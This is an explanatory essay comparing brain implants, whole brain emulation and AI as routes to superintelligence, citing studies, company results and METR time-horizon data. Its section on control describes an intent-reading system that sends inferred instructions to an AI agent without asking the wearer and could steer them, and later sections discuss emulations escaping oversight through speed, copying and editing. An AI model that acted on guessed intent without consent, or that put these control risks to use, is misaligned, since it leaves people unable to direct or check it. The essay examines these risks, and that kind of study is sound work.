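The left side is the probability that the user meant a particular sentence, given the signals. The first term on the right measures how well the signals fit that sentence, and the second measures how likely anyone would be to say it. The first term determines the result when the signals are clear, but the second has more influence when they are noisy, which moves the output towards what a typical person would have said.

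### Results so far

The longest home trial of a speech implant had one participant, Casey Harrell. He has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and other people find his speech very hard to understand. According to UC Davis' *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026), he used an implant with 256 electrodes for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He averaged 56 words a minute, and in controlled tests the system identified more than 99% of words correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000.

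The device was less accurate in everyday use. UC Davis reports that Harrell rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) gives 79%, plus 13% that he corrected, so the university's figure apparently includes the sentences he corrected.

Neuralink announced a faster result on 28 October 2026. One participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with errors in 5.8% of words, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (凤凰网, 2026). The company has not said what the participant was asked to do, or whether the performance lasted. The study will include about six people, and its main purpose is to check for harm from the device or the surgery.

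People who can neither speak nor use their hands can also type by attempting finger movements. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a system that assigns each letter of a keyboard to a finger and a position (up, down or curled). The better of the two participants reached 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6% of words after a language model corrected the output.

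Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking the right square from a grid of about 1,000 conveys roughly ten bits. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that Harrell's cursor ran at 2.90 bits a second. Neuralink says several of its participants have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits a second of an ordinary mouse user. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one of them passed 10 within a week, and gives a typing speed of 40 words a minute and a goal of 140.

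Musk had forecast much more. In 2024 he expected Neuralink to beat the world record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come", according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. He also said that only 10 to 15% of Arbaugh's electrodes were working, yet Arbaugh had set what Musk called a record. If about 150 electrodes are enough for that, the number of electrodes may not limit cursor control.

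By late November 2026, Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants, and American regulators had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. In *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Silverman stresses that the implant remains experimental. People with ALS may be eligible, but the plan does not include healthy people who want to keep up with AI.

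### Writing information in

Sending signals into the brain is much harder than reading signals from it. The most successful example, the cochlear implant, stimulates the hearing nerve rather than the brain, using about twenty electrodes. Flesher and colleagues (2021) gave a paralysed man a sense of touch from a robotic arm by stimulating his cortex, which roughly halved the time he needed to grasp and move objects. Fernández and colleagues (2021) put 96 electrodes in a blind woman's visual cortex, and she could make out simple shapes and some letters. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* describes Neuralink's plans for a visual implant called Blindsight.

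Touch and vision are easier to target with implants than thought is, because scientists know roughly which part of the cortex corresponds to which fingertip or patch of the visual field. Nobody knows where or how a brain stores the belief that Paris is in France, let alone how to add a new belief that fits with everything else the person knows. Electrodes are also imprecise, because a pulse of current activates many neurons at once.

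Among brain implants, memory implants come closest to cognitive enhancement. Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, while epilepsy patients memorised images. They then stimulated the region with patterns that had accompanied successful recall, and memory scores rose by about 35%. The effect was large, but the patients already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and many had poor memories to begin with. The stimulation helped them store what they saw but did not supply knowledge.

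Several companies want to avoid wires. Each thread that Neuralink inserts displaces brain tissue, as Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) points out. Neuralink's patent describes growing neurons outside the body and laying them on the surface of the cortex. The cells would grow into the brain, a camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would send signals to them. A patent does not require a working device, and this one does not mean that Neuralink has tried the method in people.

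Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, has raised $252 million to develop an ultrasound brain interface. Electrodes can detect only nearby neurons and reach a few millimetres into the brain, whereas ultrasound can reach many centimetres and resolve details of about a tenth of a millimetre. A cube of cortex that size still contains dozens of neurons, so the company hopes to make neurons' activity easier to detect by adding proteins to them. It has not explained how it would deliver the proteins. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* suggests gene therapy, but notes that no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain and that a dose for one adult could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years.

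Ray Kurzweil now advises Subsense, a company developing a brain interface made of nanoparticles that users would inhale through the nose. The interface would need no surgery, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*. Subsense has not yet tested it in people.

### Is the connection really the bottleneck?

The strongest evidence against Musk's diagnosis comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister. The paper sets out the calculations behind the estimate of 10 bits a second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second. Random letters carry more information each, but people type them much more slowly, which suggests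 that the fingers are not what limits the rate.

Tasks that don't involve typing give similar figures. A champion who solves a Rubik's Cube blindfolded first memorises its arrangement, one of about 43 quintillion, in roughly 5.5 seconds. Specifying the arrangement takes 65 bits, so the champion takes in about 12 bits a second. The senses take in far more. Zheng and Meister estimate that each of the eye's six million cone cells can transmit about 270 bits a second, or some 1.6 billion in total. But they conclude that an implant would let Musk's brain communicate with a computer at only about 10 bits a second, so he could use a telephone instead.

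Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski (2025) reply in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* that the 10-bit estimate leaves out much of what the brain does, such as constantly adjusting muscles to keep a person upright. The comparison with the senses is also uneven, because it sets everything the eye could transmit against only the actions that matter to a task. These objections raise the estimate for the brain as a whole, but they do less to support the argument for merging with AI, which concerns how fast people can form and express deliberate thoughts. The 10-bit estimate holds up reasonably well as a rough guide to that speed.

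At five letters a word and one bit a letter, common speeds compare as follows:

| Activity | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by attempted finger movements, best of two patients | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| Harrell's attempted speech | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink speech, one patient's first week | 75 | 6.3 |
| Fast typing by hand | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | about 150 | 12.5 |
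| Silent reading | about 240 | 20 |

The best speech implant is therefore about half as fast as talking. It can transform the life of someone who has lost their speech, but a healthy person would gain nothing from it. People also don't talk all the time when they can. Harrell's total of nearly two million words averages about nine per minute of use, far below the 56 per minute he could manage.

Paradromics' *Clinical Study* advertises more than 200 bits a second for the company's implant. This benchmark measures how much information the device can carry, not how fast a person can think of something to send.

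Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares make the corresponding point about input in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that screens already deliver information from the internet to the brain, and that the visual system absorbs words well. A screen can show a page in an instant, but the reader still needs a couple of minutes to understand it. To be faster than reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge with the person's existing beliefs and skills. They don't rule this out, but they think AI will get there first. They compare the effort to trying to keep up with the Model T by building cyborg horses with 1908 technology.

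A wide connection might still be useful for something other than words. White matter, the long fibres that link distant regions, makes up about half the human brain, compared with about a tenth in rodents. Benson-Tilsen takes this as a sign that long-range communication matters for intelligence, and suggests that implants could add more of it. He guesses that implants would need over a million connections to have a major effect on problem-solving. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 and tend to kill neurons where they enter. Neuralink plans to triple the capability of its next implant. Even if that meant three times as many electrodes, the company would need more than six triplings to get from 1,024 electrodes to a million.

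Adding connections would not remove Benson-Tilsen's main objection to joining a brain to a computer, which is that nobody knows how to write a program whose signals would help a brain think. He sees more promise in joining brains to each other, because neurons might learn to use signals from other neurons. This might take a hundredth as many connections, but he is unsure whether two linked people would be much better at solving hard problems.

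### What does the person add?

If people and AI can already communicate about as fast as people think, then the results of pairing them now give some idea of what a merger would achieve. Chess has the longest record of such pairings. A year after the computer Deep Blue beat him in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both sides could consult a computer. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill in deciding when to trust which machine. But chess programs improved until a human partner added little measurable benefit, and in top correspondence chess, where players may use programs, nearly every game now ends in a draw.

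Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in other work when they pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, for *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding AI helped when the person was the better of the two, but adding the person made the results worse when the AI was better. Pairs did relatively well at creating content such as text and images, and badly at making decisions.

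For example, suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34% of the questions, and the AI will be right in about four out of five of these cases. If the person settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair scores 80%, worse than the AI alone. If the person always knew which of them was right, the pair would score 97%. Now suppose the AI improves to 99%. Perfect judgement would then add only 0.7 percentage points, and the person would have to identify the roughly one in 43 disagreements in which the AI is wrong.

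Later studies with language models are consistent with this. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who could not, but no better than GPT-4 alone.

Members of the public did worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. Given the same cases directly, the models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted those models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or any other source they chose. Many left out important symptoms or did not take up a correct suggestion. Musk would predict this failure of communication, but people with a faster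 connection would still not have known which symptoms mattered. Newer models are far better than the ones in these studies, and a stronger model leaves less for the person to correct.

### Dependence and lost skills

A person who relies on AI may also become worse at the work. Erler and Müller distinguish a tool from an enhancement, since a calculator gives the right answer without making anyone better at arithmetic. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without one, but then scored 17% lower in an exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

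AI use can affect adults too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar set of tools. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. Experienced specialists may lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. The share in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

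### Who would be in charge?

Harrell stays in charge of what he says through his implant. The software proposes a sentence, which he can read, rate and correct. He knows what he meant, so he is the best judge of whether the sentence matches it.

Bashkansky (2026) joined Conduit, a company that wants to turn thoughts into text without surgery, and imagines a working morning there in 2027 in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*. A headband picks up the wearer's vague reactions to plots on a screen. Conduit's model turns them into clear instructions, partly by predicting what the wearer would probably say, and sends them to an AI agent without asking the wearer first. Later, the wearer briefly thinks about a lunch appointment while making coffee, and the agent starts preparing material for it.

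This would be convenient as long as the guesses were good. But the wearer never chose most of these instructions the way Harrell chooses a sentence, and might not notice if the model steadily nudged them in some direction. The risk grows as the signals get weaker, because the model then has to supply more of the content. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents this as an advantage, promising AI that can "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals". If the device also wrote to the brain, it could change what the wearer wanted, and the wearer's approval would then be weak evidence of control.

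A person also needs time to check what the machine does. A model that writes 50 words a second produces 180,000 words in an hour, which would take someone twelve and a half hours to read. An implant could send the text to the brain sooner without helping the person understand it faster. The person could still set goals and check samples of the work, as a company's directors do, but would depend on the AI's alignment just as directors depend on the honesty and competence of their staff. Merging with AI therefore doesn't remove the need to solve alignment, at least while the machine does most of the thinking.

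## Is an emulated brain an enhanced human or an artificial intelligence?

Whole brain emulation, also called uploading, would run a detailed model of a particular person's brain on a computer, whereas an implant leaves a person thinking with the same slow brain. If emulation worked, the result would be both an enhanced human and an artificial intelligence. It would start with the person's memories and values, but whoever controlled the computer could copy it, speed it up and edit it like other software. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

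### Scan, translate, run

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the standard plan, which has three steps. The first is to scan the brain, which destroys it. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. The images have to be sharp enough to show the thinnest nerve fibres, which are about 50 nanometres wide, less than a thousandth of the width of a hair.

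Next, software builds a model from the images. It traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds its synapses, the junctions where the neuron passes signals to others, and estimates how strongly each synapse acts. Finally, a computer runs the model, updating every simulated neuron thousands of times a second. The model also needs a simulated body and surroundings to provide sensory input and let it act.

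This plan is attractive because nobody has to understand how a brain produces thought. Engineers would need to know only what the parts are and how each one responds to its neighbours, much as a scribe can copy a text in a language he can't read. But the plan works only if details below some level can safely be ignored. A program that emulates an old games console can reproduce its bits and ignore the electric currents in its chips, but a simulation of turbulent water can't ignore the small eddies, because they keep changing the large ones. Most of the experts Sandberg and Bostrom consulted expected the brain's cut-off to lie somewhere between the firing of neurons and the chemistry inside them, but nobody knows yet whether they were right.

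An emulation differs from a simulation, which only has to produce the right outward behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if a friend asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would remember the holiday or know that it had forgotten.

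### From worm to human

At least 100 trillion synapses connect the 86 billion neurons of a human brain. Researchers have mapped complete brains only in much smaller animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | What the models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All of it | Basic movement |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Some circuits, such as those for feeding and grooming |
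| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Very simple neurons in human numbers, without any real person's wiring |

The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It is especially useful because researchers had recorded many of these neurons while the mouse was alive, so they can compare the wiring with the cells' activity. In September 2026, Google and its partners published a map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map to date, and *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* (Tom's Hardware) reports that it has more than 166,000 neurons.

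Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in the original worm map cost about $16,500 in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Much of the expense has come from checking the software's tracing by hand. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the tracing $7–21 billion. Better AI has since cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging.

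A wiring diagram does not show how each neuron behaves, and recordings from living brains are much less complete than such diagrams. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons.

The best-known result of 2026 is a virtual fly made by the company Eon Systems. It follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up, and then eats. The Decoder covered the announcement in March in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest.

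Eon connected existing models of the fly's brain and body. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes the body's sensations to the brain and the brain's commands to the body. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but Eon uses only a few and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The brain model steers the fly, but separate software that learned to imitate walking flies produces the leg movements. What the simulated fly sees hardly affects its behaviour.

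The virtual fly also doesn't learn and largely lacks hormones and hunger, although a real fly responds to sugar differently when it is starving than when it has just eaten. Eon accepts that its fly does not prove that wiring alone can reproduce the animal's behaviour. A map published in June 2026 traces how a fly's nervous system connects with the rest of its body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, the map challenges the idea of central control. A model of the brain alone may therefore leave out part of what controls the animal.

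### What the models leave out

The most important omission is slow change. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen says that scientists partly understand what happens in a neuron within a second, but know little about processes that take more than five seconds. Learning depends on these slower processes. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and over days new ones form, old ones disappear, and genes inside the cell switch on and off.

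Most current models keep the strength of every synapse fixed. A human emulation built this way might answer a question sensibly, but it could not form a lasting memory of the question. A scan cannot show how synapses change, because it captures a brain at a single moment. To learn that, researchers would have to examine the same synapse repeatedly in a working brain, but the sharpest microscopes work only on dead tissue.

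Small errors in an emulation's rules for learning could matter a great deal. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, points out that people can often still think and talk after losing a large piece of brain, but a drug that slightly alters brain chemistry can change their mood or stop them from forming memories. By analogy, an emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem like the original person at first and then drift, as though on a drug that never wore off. A test lasting a few minutes would not reveal the drift.

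### A person who runs as software

If engineers solved these problems, an emulated lawyer could become a thousand lawyers overnight, all with the same childhood memories. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, adds that someone could save a copy at peak productivity and restart from it whenever the emulation tired. This might suit the emulation, but it would also suit a government that wanted to keep its goals fixed. A thief who copied the files could also run the person. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that openly shared technology would make emulation safer if the computers can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if they cannot.

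Speed would change an emulation's life even more. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through a year in about 8.8 hours. If a human colleague took ten seconds to answer a question, the wait would feel like nearly three hours to the emulation.

Present hardware is far from this. The 2026 memo assumes that the computer must update the whole brain for every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. At 1,000 times human speed, each update would have to finish in a ten-millionth of a second. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so no signal could cross a large data centre. The memo estimates, very roughly and with help from the AI model Claude, that current technology would allow about five times human speed. One emulation would need the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, costing about $40,000 an hour.

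Emulation would preserve some kinds of human continuity better than others. A faithful emulation would keep a person's values and memories, though whether it would be the same person is disputed. It would not continue the biological lineage, and its control over its own future would depend on who controlled the computer it ran on.

### Would emulations be safer than other AI?

Salamon, who developed her argument with Carl Shulman, thinks building emulations first would probably make the arrival of superintelligence safer. People have long experience of human minds and could prepare rules for emulations before they existed. Emulations would also have human values from the start, so developers would not have to work out how to put them into a machine.

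Emulations might also provide more time to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. Salamon gives the example of a country four years ahead of its rivals in an arms race. If its emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would experience those four years as 4,000, but at five times human speed they would experience only 20. The computers they used for tests would not speed up with them, so a three-month test of a new AI system would feel like 250 years to the faster emulations. Salamon counts this as an advantage, because the AI systems would improve slowly from the emulations' point of view and be easier to keep track of.

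She also recognises that the plan's main weakness is that emulations could themselves build more powerful AI, and would do so faster than people. They could also try to make themselves cleverer, but she warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but objects to the research needed to produce one. A project would solve parts of the problem long before it solved the whole. For example, it might work out how a patch of cortex learns without being able to reproduce anyone's character. AI developers could use that discovery at once, while the project might take many more years to finish its emulation, or never finish. The essay guesses that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm.

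Some developers are already looking for such discoveries. The startup Flourish has raised $500 million to build brain-inspired AI that it hopes will use much less power than today's language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The essay quotes one of its neuroscientists, who wants data to support "the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain.

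Benson-Tilsen also doubts that an emulation would keep its human values. Where scientists could not measure how some part of the brain works, they would be tempted to train a neural network to fill the gap. It is easier to test whether the resulting emulation is useful than whether it is human, so training would tend to favour usefulness. Benson-Tilsen expects the gaps to fall in the structures beneath the cortex, which are more varied than the cortex and so harder to model. These structures have much to do with what people want and care about, so an emulation might reproduce a person's intelligence well but their kindness badly.

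One defence of brain emulation research is that it may not help AI developers much. Randal Koene and Sandberg reached this conclusion because copying a brain does not necessarily require understanding its algorithms. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* recounts their conclusion but argues that pure copying would not work in practice. Scientists would have to test their methods on small pieces of brain first, and anyone able to copy a whole brain could also copy a useful part.

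The other reply defends only mapping the brain's wiring, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes did in 2023. A commenter on the essay argues that the cortex learns in much the same way throughout, so small studies can reveal its method without a map of the whole brain. Human drives such as loneliness and compassion depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons outside the cortex. Scientists characterise about ten of these groups a year, so characterising them all would take centuries at this rate. Scientists could use wiring maps to choose which groups to study first, which could help them design AI with kinder motives.

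The case for mapping is stronger than the case for emulation research in general, because the benefits of mapping do not depend on finishing an emulation. The danger from current projects also looks small. The essay concedes that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and the 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. But that estimate is an average over projects, most of which fall short. A project that discovered how the brain learns would be much more useful to AI developers, and would also be the most likely to produce a working emulation.

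Timing is another problem for Salamon's plan. According to the memo, human-level AI will probably arrive well before emulation, and even a superintelligence would need about a year to develop emulation. On that timeline, emulations could come first only if governments held back other AI while scientists finished developing emulation.

### An economy of copies

The economist Robin Hanson assumes in *The Age of Em* (2016) that emulations, or "ems", arrive before other human-level AI, and works out what would follow. Once running an em cost less than paying a human worker, employers would copy the best workers as often as they liked. Competition among the copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware and power they run on. Hanson expects most ems to descend from a few hundred unusually productive people, and the typical em to run at about 1,000 times human speed. The economy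 might double every month or so. Ordinary people could no longer earn a living by working, but those who owned shares or property could become rich.

At the memo's estimated prices, an em's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as that of a professional paid $200 an hour. Prices would have to fall a long way before Hanson's em economy could begin, and even then other AI might do the same work for less.

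Hanson expects ems to remain recognisably human, with friendships and love affairs, because a brain is too complex for anyone to redesign. But an employer could change a brain without understanding it. It could make a thousand copies of a worker, alter each one slightly at random, keep whichever worked longest without complaint, and repeat the process with copies of that one. This resembles iterated embryo selection, except that each round might take an afternoon.

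Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes where such competition could lead. If play, affection or even consciousness took up time and computing power without increasing output, firms that removed them would undercut firms that did not. Eventually the economy might consist of highly productive minds that enjoyed nothing. Hanson's ems might keep their human traits for a while, since many jobs need trust and teamwork, but only traits that earned at least as much as they cost to run would be safe. Laws could forbid employers to edit or select ems in this way, but they would have to take effect quickly, because an em running at 1,000 times human speed would have more than 80 years of subjective time to change during a month of legislative debate.

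## Why might artificial superintelligence go further and faster?

An emulated person would be powerful mostly because they would be software, and other AI systems already have the same advantages. They can run on hardware far larger than a brain, and their developers can copy them exactly and replace them with better versions every few months. How soon this could lead to superintelligence depends on how much each generation of models helps to build the next, and on how much of the work has to wait for physical processes.

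### What software can do that a brain cannot

A processor's cycles are several million times faster than the firing of the fastest human neurons, but this ratio exaggerates the difference in useful speed. A language model that writes 50 words a second is about 25 times as fast as a fast typist. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems.)

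Signals also travel faster in machines. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 120 metres a second, so a signal takes a little over a millisecond to cross a brain. In that time, light in a glass fibre travels about 250 kilometres. A machine the size of a small country could therefore send signals from one end to the other as quickly as a brain does.

An artificial superintelligence also wouldn't have to fit inside a skull. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI linked 100,000 processors in one building in Memphis. However, they needed roughly 150 megawatts, enough to power more than seven million human brains at about 20 watts each.

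A trained model is a file of numbers. A fast link in a data centre can copy a trillion of them, at two bytes each, in under three minutes, and the copy can do everything the original can. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem for 88 hours in 2026. That is 880,000 hours of work, about what 440 people do in a year.

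Copies of an AI model can pool what they learn. During training, thousands of copies work through different examples, and the software averages the resulting adjustments and applies the average to every copy. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that this lets digital systems share knowledge far faster than people, who have to pass it on a sentence at a time. But the pooling mostly stops when training ends. If a model finds a better method in one conversation, it can't use that method in the next unless someone saves it as a note or trains the model on it.

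Developers can also look inside a model and change it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the company's model Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They could undo the change completely, which surgeons cannot do after altering a brain. Still, researchers understand only a small part of what a model's numbers do, so they improve models mostly by training them further.

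### How an intelligence explosion would work

The pace of an intelligence explosion, the loop I. J. Good imagined in which machines design ever better machines, depends on how much each cycle improves the system and how long the cycle takes. If every cycle raises capability by a fraction *g* and lasts *T* years, then after *t* years:

**capability = starting capability × (1 + g)^(t/T)**

A child conceived today would need 20 to 25 years to become a scientist who could improve the methods of enhancement. Iterated embryo selection would speed up breeding in the laboratory, but the resulting children would still need that long to grow up and train. A new generation of AI models takes months. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR added five successive OpenAI GPT models to its chart.

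Suppose that a generation of enhanced children gains 50% in research ability, and a generation of models only 5%:

| | Enhanced children | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per cycle | 50% | 5% |
| Length of a cycle | 25 years | 6 months |
| Cycles in 25 years | 1 | 50 |
| Ability after 25 years | 1.5 times the start | 11.5 times the start |

The percentages are invented, and no test measures intelligence on a scale that would give them an exact meaning. But they illustrate how much the length of the cycle matters. The models gain their first 50% in four and a half years, before the children start school.

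Constant percentage gains at constant intervals produce exponential growth. For an explosion, the gains have to grow or the cycles have to get shorter. If the first cycle takes six months and each later cycle takes 10% less time than the last, an endless series of cycles would fit into five years. In practice, the time needed to train a model or run an experiment would keep the cycles from shrinking to nothing. The loop could also slow down if the easy improvements ran out faster than the models got better at finding hard ones.

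### METR's time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon, introduced by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), is the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task takes people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

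This horizon was about an hour for the best public model in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year. (A rise from one hour to 27 in twenty months is a little slower, with a doubling every 4.2 months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks.)

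A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, and it doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person can do in that time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and, for the headline figure, answers that a computer can check. METR compares the people it times to new hires, since they don't know the project beforehand, and an experienced employee might need much less time. The horizon is also set at a 50% success rate, which is far from reliable. When GPT-5's horizon was estimated at a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

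The growth rate is better established than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same is true of the newest estimate of 27 hours, the actual horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

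Equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty either. The statistician William Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that AI systems have hardly more trouble with 30-minute tasks than with 2-minute ones. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this difference does not inflate the growth in time horizons since then.

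Models do worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside AI companies are lower too. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in one specialised area. This suggests that the 50% horizon for everyday research at OpenAI is nearer to three hours than to 27. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds that METR's trend overstates the horizon by 33 times for OpenAI's own work and 41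 times for Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful, because Naam had to estimate METR's side of the comparison from another benchmark and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But the gap is large enough to matter when predicting when AI could run a laboratory or a company.

### Problems that had defeated human minds

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For generations, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed at some point in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI had run the 10,000 agents on this problem.

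On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved, with heavy use of AI, that blowup can happen without any outside force. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that nearly repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Experts had thought this strategy might work, according to the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

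Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as one counts upwards. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a tight limit on the estimate's error. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

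The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that this version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true, but it may take them a long time to learn why.

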